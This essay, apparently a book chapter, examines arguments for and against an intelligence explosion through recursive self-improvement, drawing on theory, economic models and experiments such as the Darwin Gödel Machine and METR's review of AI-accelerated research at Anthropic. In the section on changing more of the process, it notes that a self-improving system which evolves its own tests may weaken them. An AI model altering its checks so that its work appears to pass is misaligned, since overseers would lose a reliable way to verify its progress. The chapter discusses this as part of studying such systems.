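Real models also pass on their systematic errors, as weak teachers do. Each generation gets information about the original data only from the previous one, so it cannot recover anything that earlier generations lost.

*On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026) argues from theorems about this kind of training that the singularity is not near for language models that improve themselves this way. The theorems concern the case where the contribution of outside data shrinks towards zero, which developers can avoid. In the idiom example, if people write 100 new sentences for each generation of 1,000, the chance that at least one contains the idiom is about 9.5%, so a lost idiom will return after about ten generations on average. Keeping the original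 data and adding to it is better still. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, whose 2024 work Finzi and colleagues cite, found that models avoided collapse when generated data accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing it.

Filtering out wrong answers helps in a different way, as it did for the students of weak teachers. But a filter can only remove answers, so it won't bring back a lost idiom, and if it keeps mostly conventional answers, it will reduce variety further.

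Training on self-generated data does not necessarily ruin a program. AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself, with its search and the rules of Go to correct its errors. A model trained on its own essays has no comparable check, so for open-ended work the risk of collapse depends largely on whether anyone can supply a good enough judge.

### No free lunch

Suppose that each of three boxes contains a 0 or a 1. You open the first two and guess what is in the third. There are eight ways to fill the boxes, and any guessing rule will be right for exactly four of them. Guessing that the third box matches the second does well if neighbouring boxes tend to match, and equally badly if they tend to differ.

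In the 1990s, David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all search methods, including blind guessing, perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Chollet used this result in his essay against the intelligence explosion to argue that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence specialized for particular problems. Yampolskiy also cites the theorems as a reason why searching through all possible designs for minds would be hopeless.

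The neuroscientist Erik Hoel develops the idea most fully in an essay for The Intrinsic Perspective, first published in 2017. He admits that the theorems give equal weight to every possible problem, however unlikely, so he relies on a looser principle that getting better at some things makes you worse at others. He compares superintelligence to an organism that is fitter than every other species in every environment. It would have to resist heat better than the bacteria in deep-sea vents, reproduce faster than any bacterium and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Evolution can't produce such an organism, even though we can define it. In the same way, Hoel thinks, no single brain or network could play perfect Go and also tell funny stories, factor enormous numbers and plan world domination.

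The theorems themselves are no obstacle, because the problems we face are not a random sample of all possible problems. Nearly all possible problems are noise, like predicting coin flips, and no method is any good at them. The problems people care about have patterns, such as the weak links between parts that Ashby thought a search could exploit. A reader of Hoel's essay pointed out that if the theorems ruled out an AI better than humans at most real problems, they would also rule out humans being better than lizards at them.

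Hoel's looser principle is more plausible, because a system with limited resources faces trade-offs. But a trade-off is unavoidable only when a system is as good as its resources allow. A poorly designed system may be bad at everything, and it can improve at one task without getting worse at others. An AI system also doesn't have to make the trade-offs that evolution made for animals. It can do without the ability to throw spears and use those resources for mathematics, and it can call a separate program to play Go.

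An AI also doesn't need to be perfect at anything to surpass the best humans, and Hoel offers no reason to think that those humans are close to the limit. In a later note, he accepts that single systems now do well at many tasks, and he expects AI with human-level general intelligence in his lifetime, but he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. The same reader compares this position to arguing that no machine can be superhumanly fast because nothing can exceed the speed of light.

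## Whether repeated improvements add up to superhuman intelligence

A designer who can make a weak system a little better, and can tell that it is better, can try to improve it again. Whether repeated improvements lead past human level depends on how large the later gains are. The best-known argument for large gains comes from the British statistician I. J. Good.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

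This argument starts with a machine already far smarter than any human, so it doesn't by itself show that people can build one. Good offered only a guess about that. He thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

Chalmers filled in the earlier stages. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

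1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise assumes that no disaster, shortage of resources or decision to stop gets in the way.

AI+ is general superhuman intelligence, and the argument for reaching it needs only premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 adds Good's intelligence explosion, so someone can reject that premise and still expect machines to surpass every human.

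Chalmers supports premise 2 by arguing that people will probably produce AI by a method they can easily improve. Machine learning is probably such a method, because designers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Biological reproduction isn't, because parents can't make their children geniuses by getting better at conceiving them.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers supports premise 3 by comparing the first AI+ with its creator. The AI+ is more intelligent, so it should be able to design something better than anything its creator could design. Its creator designed the AI+, so the AI+ should be able to design something better than itself.

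That shows a next step is possible, but not how big it is. Chalmers therefore adds the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a system 10% more intelligent than its maker can make a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. At that rate, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations.

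His evidence for the thesis is thin. He says that Turing's advantage over an average person in design ability was fairly small, yet it was enough for Turing to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, answers that this is one case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that intelligence is not the same as skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. I think both objections succeed.

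In his reply to critics, Chalmers repeats a parody of the argument that a teacher in one of his audiences suggested. Suppose we train a superteacher, better at teaching than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better ones, causing a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this, partly because a pupil's brain limits how much the pupil can learn. The analogy isn't exact, since engineers can give a machine more memory and processors, but it shows that being better at something doesn't guarantee producing successors who are better by the same proportion.

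### Three patterns of gains

Suppose there were a scale of intelligence on which human level is 1, and that the starting system scores 0.6. Its future depends on how the gains change from one step to the next:

| Gain at each step | Level after 6 steps | Level after 100 steps | In the long run |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 10% every time | 1.06 | over 8,000 | Grows without limit |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, halving each time | 0.73 | 0.73 | Never gets past 0.73 |
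| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the step number) | 0.76 | 1.00 | Grows without limit, but very slowly |

The proportionality thesis predicts constant gains of 10%. The system passes human level at the sixth step, and its gains stay the same. In practice, this would mean that every improvement made further improvements of the same size possible.

If each gain were half the size of the last, the process would be using up a fixed stock of improvements, as when mechanics tune an engine without changing its design. Chalmers considers diminishing returns of this kind perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

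If each step's gain is 10% divided by the step number, there is always another improvement to make, but each is harder to find. The system passes human level at about the hundredth step and reaches twice human level after about 100,000. At one step a month, it would match humans in a little over eight years, but it would take more than 8,000 years to become twice as intelligent, and growth that slow would not be an intelligence explosion.

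A system can pass human level, set here at 1, even if each gain is half the one before. The halving gains in the table raise the system's level by about 21% in total, so a system that started at 0.9 would end up at 1.09. A system that started at 0.6 but gained 50%, then 25%, then 12.5% and so on would reach 1.43. And if humans can build a machine even slightly better than themselves, that machine is already above human level, however small the later gains are.

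The AI researcher Drew McDermott argued against Chalmers that ever-smaller gains will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined each step as at least a fixed size. This answers the objection as stated, but leaves open whether steps of that size will continue. According to Chalmers, McDermott allowed that there could be hundreds of AI+ systems but doubted that there would be AI++.

### Why nobody has such a scale

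The numbers in the table are only illustrative, because no agreed scale of intelligence exists. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even people who agree that intelligence is real and important disagree about what it is. AI researchers instead test many separate abilities, usually by counting the share of tasks a system completes. But a system that already completes 90% of the tasks can't score ten times higher.

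The choice of scale can also make the same progress look steady or explosive. If each chess program is 200 Elo points stronger than the last, the ratings rise in a straight line, but the odds of beating a fixed opponent roughly triple with each program, which is exponential growth. Chalmers accepts that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one.

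But stretching or compressing a scale doesn't change the order of the systems on it. A machine that scores above the best human still does so after we take logarithms of the scores. The choice of scale therefore matters much less to the claim that machines can surpass humans than to the claim that they will do so explosively. The first claim still depends on which abilities we count, since a machine may be better than people at mathematics and worse at strategy.

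Chalmers also restates his argument without the word "intelligence". If better programmers can create even better programmers, programming ability could explode. This would bring an explosion in science only if scientific ability, or at least the ability to build good scientists, rises with programming ability. He calls whether this happens a substantive open question.

### Chollet: civilization does the designing

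Chollet argues against an intelligence explosion by claiming that no single human brain can design an intelligence greater than its own. If one could, he says in a passage quoted by Mind Matters, it would already have happened "over billions of trials". But almost none of those billions of people tried, and until the 1940s none of them had an electronic computer. Even if he is right about single brains, a group might still succeed, as teams design airliners that no one person has designed from scratch.

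Chollet argues more convincingly that much of what we call human intelligence lies outside our brains, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. Civilization has long used these tools to build better ones. In his view this has produced only linear progress, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. He therefore expects that a very clever machine would be one more contributor to the process and would not change its pace much.

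In the reply that MIRI published, Yudkowsky doubts that many brains combine their abilities as well as this suggests. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated online, guided by four chess masters. People can exchange ideas only by talking and writing, which is slow, and a machine with direct access to its own tools would not have this problem. Yudkowsky also asks why Chollet's reasoning wouldn't show that humans can do little more than chimpanzees, since chimpanzees depend on their environment too.

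He accepts that bottlenecks matter. If AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but their computers stayed the same, he guesses that progress might speed up only 50-fold, which would still fit fifty years of research into one. He also points out that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks, because people find ways around them.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of Chollet's essay but not with its claim that progress is linear. He thinks science has been accelerating because it uses its own results. Quantum physics, for example, helps engineers build better computers, and computer simulations help physicists. Barak expects the acceleration to come from better tools rather than from simulated geniuses, which is close to Chollet's view of how progress happens.

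Chollet still expects superhuman AI. In an interview clip, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but says it typically doesn't lead to an explosion. Even if he is right that no AI could design an AI smarter than itself alone, a civilization that built one generation of superhuman AI could use it to help build the next.

### Programs that improve themselves once

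The science fiction writer Ted Chiang makes a different objection in his New Yorker essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, describes the essay as a careful examination of the worry that programs will endlessly design better versions of themselves. Chiang compares these programs to compilers, which translate human-written code into instructions a computer can run.

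Suppose someone writes the code for a new compiler that makes programs run three times as fast. They have only an old compiler to translate it with, so the first working copy of the new compiler is slow and takes 60 seconds to do a job. When they use this copy to translate the new compiler's own code, the result does the same job in 20 seconds. Repeating the process produces an identical program that also takes 20 seconds, so the compiler can't improve itself a second time.

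Chiang's compiler example shows that a program doesn't necessarily keep getting better when applied to itself. But a compiler is supposed to preserve what a program does, and it doesn't search for better ways to compile, so every round uses the same methods. In AlphaGo Zero's training, each round of games gave the network new results to learn from. To improve repeatedly, an AI system has to add something new in each round, such as an untried algorithm or the result of an experiment. The compiler example is no evidence that systems that do this will stop below human level.

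In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh raises a related doubt by distinguishing being good at a task from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Deep learning made computers much better at recognizing speech, but people still had to improve deep learning themselves. The distinction is correct, but it matters less when the task is AI research, since a system that gets better at finding learning algorithms can help improve its successors. AI systems now do some of this work.

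Walsh also sees no reason to think that human intelligence is a tipping point after which progress speeds up. For the same reason, it is unlikely to be a stopping point. He suggests that intelligence may have limits, which need not lie far above us. Of the obstacles he lists, only a limit at human level would prevent machines from surpassing us, but he says there is no reason to suppose that we are at or close to the limit. When he wrote the article, he doubted that there would be runaway growth but predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

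### When ideas get harder to find

Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion starts with how much growth it would require. Advocates of the explosion idea usually have in mind machines hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. At the same rate, the system at 0.6 of human level would pass humans in 26 years. Growth can also look explosive for a while and then slow down, as world population growth did after a 1960 extrapolation had the population becoming infinite in 2026.

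He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold. Using AI researchers wouldn't solve this, because the remaining discoveries would be just as hard for them to make.

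Bottlenecks could slow progress further. If engineers can speed up only the steps that take nine tenths of a process's time, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast, however fast those steps become. New factories and power stations take time to build, and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Thorstad also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in several fields, including chess, Go and weather forecasting. The chess and Go results depend on the choice of scale, because the researchers measured playing strength in Elo points. The weather forecasting result is harder to dismiss.

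These are good reasons to doubt that intelligence will grow a thousandfold in a few years, but much weaker reasons to doubt that machines will surpass us, and Thorstad doesn't use them that way. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, and he says that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Going from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them could be that small a step.

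### Returns to AI research

The history of chips shows that progress can continue while ideas get harder to find, as long as research effort grows fast enough. In recursive self-improvement, better AI supplies the additional effort. Economists have therefore tried to work out whether each improvement would add enough effort to produce the next.

Many of their models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

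dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is the amount of research effort, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time will partly duplicate one another's work. The larger β is, the faster ideas get harder to find.

Now suppose that AI can do research as well as people, and that A measures how efficiently it uses computer chips. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. With a fixed number of chips, C, research effort is therefore C · A, and the equation becomes

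dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

Ord explains that growth is exponential if the exponent of A is exactly 1, and faster than exponential if it is greater than 1. The exponent is greater than 1 when λ is greater than β, so whether growth accelerates or slows depends on λ/β, the returns to research. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort so far.

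To see what this ratio means in practice, suppose that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and that β is 1. Ten doublings, which make AI about a thousand times as efficient, then take the following times:

| Returns to research (λ/β) | Time for ten doublings |
|---:|---:|
| 0.45 | 95 years |
| 0.8 | 20 years |
| 1 | 10 years |
| 1.07 | 8 years |
| 2.52 | 1.5 years |

With returns below 1, progress slows but never stops. The equation has no ceiling, so it can't produce the pattern in which a system stalls at 0.73. Finding that returns are below 1 is therefore evidence against an explosion but not against continued improvement.

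Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates the returns to research effort at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, each doubling of research effort would make AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep progress from slowing. Other published central estimates range from about 0.8 to 4.

Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must improve in both efficiency and capability. In the simple equation, enough mediocre researchers can replace any excellent one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Improving only efficiency leaves research held up by the tasks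 that still need people, while improving only capability spreads a fixed number of chips over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Progress accelerates only if both returns are above 1, which happened in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the speed of efficiency progress. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

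Tadepalli's model covers only the chips that run AI researchers, not those needed for experiments or for training new models. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that the effect of including these chips depends on whether researchers can make up for a shortage by thinking harder. If they can, the condition for an explosion is again that λ is greater than β. If they can't, additional AI researchers wait for chips, and an explosion requires ideas to get *easier* to find as technology advances. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could have started an explosion without AI.

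Gains in efficiency are also not the same as gains in intelligence. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that lower running costs give a company more AI researchers, while lower training costs give it more capable ones, and that it is unclear how to combine the two in a single number. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves modelling research taste and vision to future work. Ord says that a model in which A is efficiency describes a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. A million human-level AI researchers might discover more than any human team, but none of them would individually be smarter than a person.

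### How long each round takes

Progress also depends on how long it takes to build each successor. In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff imagined AIs that do research and double the speed of computers in two years. The AIs then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If this pattern continues, computers become infinitely fast after four years.

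Nobody literally expects AI to become infinitely capable by a particular date. Ord proves that this can't happen if every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, however short, no matter how much AI gains in each round. He thinks a minimum is very likely, since training a model or manufacturing a chip can't take zero time. Even with a minimum, growth could still be faster than exponential.

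Passing human level requires only a finite number of rounds. With constant gains of 10%, the system that starts at 0.6 needs six rounds. If every round takes two years, this takes 12 years. If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, it takes just under four years.

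## AI systems that now help to build their successors

Some AI programs already rewrite their own code, and AI companies use each generation of models to help build the next. In each case, it matters which part of the system improves, who judges the improvement, and whether the system also gets better at making further improvements.

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the introspection threshold for language models, sort self-improving systems by the part they change. A system can revise its prompts, store reusable skills, adjust its weights, or rewrite the code that surrounds the model. They also borrow Yampolskiy's distinction between systems that get better at their tasks and systems that get better at improving. In their view, nearly all current systems only get better at their tasks, and no deployed system has convincingly become better at improving.

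### An agent that rewrites its own code

One experiment tested both abilities. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent, which is a language model plus code that lets it act on a computer. The model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its weights never changed. The surrounding code gave the agent one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing whole files. The Darwin Gödel Machine then repeated five steps:

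1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, which at first contains only the original. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature that might help.
3. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200.
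5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test that uses open-source software projects. The original agent had solved 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

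The Polyglot run also shows how selection inflates scores. The best agent had scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search. With so few tasks, luck typically moves a score by six or seven percentage points, so choosing the top scorer among dozens of agents tends to favor a lucky one. About two thirds of the apparent gain remained on the full benchmark.

The changes were the kind a competent programmer might make. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it and to replace a single piece of text. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one. These changes helped other models too. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran both agents with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The improvements were evidently not specific to SWE-bench, because the agent that had evolved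 on it also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, without having practised on Polyglot.

The researchers tested whether the agents also got better at making improvements by running a version in which the original agent wrote every change. That version's scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. The full version kept improving for longer, so the better agents were probably also better at writing improvements.

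Another version kept no archive of earlier agents and built each change on the latest working agent, so a bad change made later improvements harder. In the full SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A program that discarded every agent that did worse than its parent would not have found the best agent.

This is evidence of recursive self-improvement, but only in a small part of the system. The agents could not change the model, the tests or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also assumed that an agent that does better on programming tests is better at modifying itself. The assumption is reasonable because self-modification is a programming task, but an agent also has to decide which changes are worth making.

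### Changing more of the process

An agent that programs well may have descendants that program poorly. Suppose agent A solves 45% of the tasks and its descendants average 40%, while agent B solves 35% and its descendants average 48%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would tend to favour A, at least until A had many children. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by the productivity of whole clades, each made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. B is the better parent by that standard, and selecting for good descendants comes closer to selecting for the ability to improve.

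According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also rewrite the procedure that produces their modifications, and this has led to gains in more than one domain. For instance, if a program writes better code after studying its three worst failures, it can make that study a standard step in improving itself.

In Zhang and colleagues' Red Queen Gödel Machine, the evaluators evolve along with the agents, within limited periods that keep the standard from shifting too erratically. This is useful because once every agent passes nearly all the tests, the scores no longer show which one is best. But a process that can change its own tests may also make them worse, so somebody still needs an independent way to check the result.

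Most loops of this kind level off quickly. Models that criticize and rewrite their own answers stop gaining after a few rounds, and Zhang and colleagues add that models often fail to correct an error even when they are shown where it is. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept improving for longer because it had real test results to work with. Its designers don't know whether it would have continued to improve in a longer run, and they say that the underlying model limits what it can do. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve at most 60% of the tasks even with ideal code around it, rewriting the code would never get the agent past 60%, and someone would have to train a better model to go further.

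Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has slightly sped up the training of Gemini, the family of AI models it relies on. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose changes to programs, tests the results automatically, and builds on the best ones. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which reduced the total training time by 1%.

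The two percentages differ so much because that calculation took up only about a twentieth of the training time. Saving 1% shortens a 100-day training run to 99 days. If each new model saved another 1%, it would take 69 models to halve the training time. The evaluator was excellent, since anyone can time a calculation and check its result, but a faster calculation does not by itself make the model more intelligent. The company still has to put the saved time to use, for example in a longer training run or more experiments.

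### People and models as one designer

At AI companies, people and models together improve the whole system, including the weights and the research process. The designer here is the staff and the models they use.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude was writing about 80% of Anthropic's code by the middle of 2026. By September the figure was over 90%, according to Infobae's October report on the company's securities filing. Models have also improved at reproducing published research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024, on the CORE-Bench benchmark, AI systems could rerun a paper's code and confirm its results about 20% of the time. Fifteen months later, their scores were close to the maximum.

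Research requires deciding what to do, as well as writing code and rerunning experiments. Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. People may choose worst at such points, though, so the test doesn't show that Claude would do as well running a whole project.

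In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating, which is a weakness. If Claude had really led 10% of the work, and the raters recognized all of that but also credited Claude with a fifth of the work that people led, they would have reported 28%.

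A constant bias of that size can't explain the increase, because it would have produced a high figure in February too. If the method stayed the same, either Claude's role grew a great deal or the raters' mistakes did. The raters' mistakes could have grown because a model that writes longer and more confident plans may look more like the leader of a project. Even if Claude leads a quarter of the work, its share of the progress may be different, because a few decisions about how to train a model may matter more than hundreds of routine experiments.

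### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An outside assessment avoids some of these problems. From August to October 2026, METR staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their main conclusion that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

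Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025, and the answer depends on how one does the analysis:

| Basis of the estimate | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---:|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
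| Alternative analyses of the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval in the first row is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, and that METR thought most alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later increase. The METR team was not unanimous about the conclusion.

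METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors played a larger role in late 2025. If we take these central figures at face value and assume that the contributions add up, AI adds 0.8 times the old pace and other factors add 0.2 times, for a total of twice the old pace. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

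It is harder to establish what caused the acceleration than to establish that it happened. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls in October, staff said on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticized a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report for its sample size and framing, and because earlier research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

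A twelvefold personal speed-up and a twofold company speed-up could both be real. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to connect them. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning has three parts:

1. Models improve through better software and through more training compute. If only software progress speeds up, it must more than double for overall progress to double. For example, if software used to account for half of the progress, it now has to advance three times as fast.
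2. Software progress needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much research labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra puts it at perhaps ten times by now, with a great deal of uncertainty.

This is close to the twelvefold figure from the polls, but the agreement isn't strong support for either number. If labour counts for only a third in step 2 and experiments for two thirds, making software progress two to three times as fast would take 8 to 27 times as much labour. Cotra's calculation also assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so it can't be independent evidence that AI did. It does explain how a researcher could get through experiments much faster while the company's models improved only twice as fast.

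The most serious weakness is that outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. The redacted evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Publishing it might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

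Anthropic's public risk report in August was more cautious than the private version. It described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

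METR also found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Whether this continues depends on the returns to research, which nobody has measured precisely.

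### Choosing experiments better than experts

If AI only wrote code faster than people, human judgment about which experiments to run would soon hold up progress. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) therefore measured AI models' judgment about experiments separately from their programming skill. In each of eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, the tested model described an experiment in words. A second AI model, the same one in every trial, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the result. The tested model then chose the next experiment, and this continued until it had used 40 hours on a single AI chip or five days had passed.

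Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts with experience at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting the results, and the best attempt became the standard. If an expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model counted as twice as efficient.

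Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final results, measured against the experts' final scores, has not accelerated in this way. It has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. Efficiency can improve faster than final quality because progress within a task slows down. Suppose an expert scores 95 after 20 hours and 100 after 40, while a model scores 100 after 20 hours and 105 after 40. The model's final result is only 5% better, but it reached 100 in half the time, and being twice as efficient is still valuable to a company short of chips.

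The models' ideas were also conventional. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions from 18 models. Many combined known methods and some modified them, but none contained an invented component. They also found no inventions in roughly 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The experts invented nothing either. Among their submissions, 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined several and 8% modified one. So the absence of inventions can't explain any difference between the models and the experts, and the tasks may not have required them. But if later progress in AI depends on new ideas, TasteVal provides no evidence that models can supply them.

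The experts were better in one respect. The strongest first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. The model Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance, a mistake that can make a series of changes look like progress when it isn't.

The tasks had quick and reliable scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The experts had worked with the scoring method, so the second comparison is unfair to the model, and with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. The models sensibly built their own tests, but an older model's tests often predicted the real scores poorly.

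TasteVal also gave the models their research problems, and models seem to be worse at choosing problems themselves. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while the estimated agreement among people was 77%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was just over a third of the way from guessing to human agreement. A low score could also mean that the model has good but unusual taste, though nothing in the result suggests that.

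### How much of the designer is a machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a counterexample to the designer-limit claim if we compare whole agents on programming tasks, since an agent that solved 20% of the tasks had a descendant that solved 50%. A defender of the claim can reply that both agents used the same language model, which merely got better tools, like a person given a notebook. That reply is fair for the model but less convincing for the agent, because the agents wrote the tools themselves, and those tools also made a newer and stronger model three times as successful.

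No AI system is known to have built a more generally intelligent one on its own. Google DeepMind's engineers chose which calculations AlphaEvolve should work on, and people at Anthropic still supervise the projects that Claude leads. Both companies also supply enormous computing power, as well as tests that people helped to design. A defender of the view that a designer can't build something more intelligent than itself can therefore argue that people, who remain better at choosing research problems, provided the intelligence that mattered.

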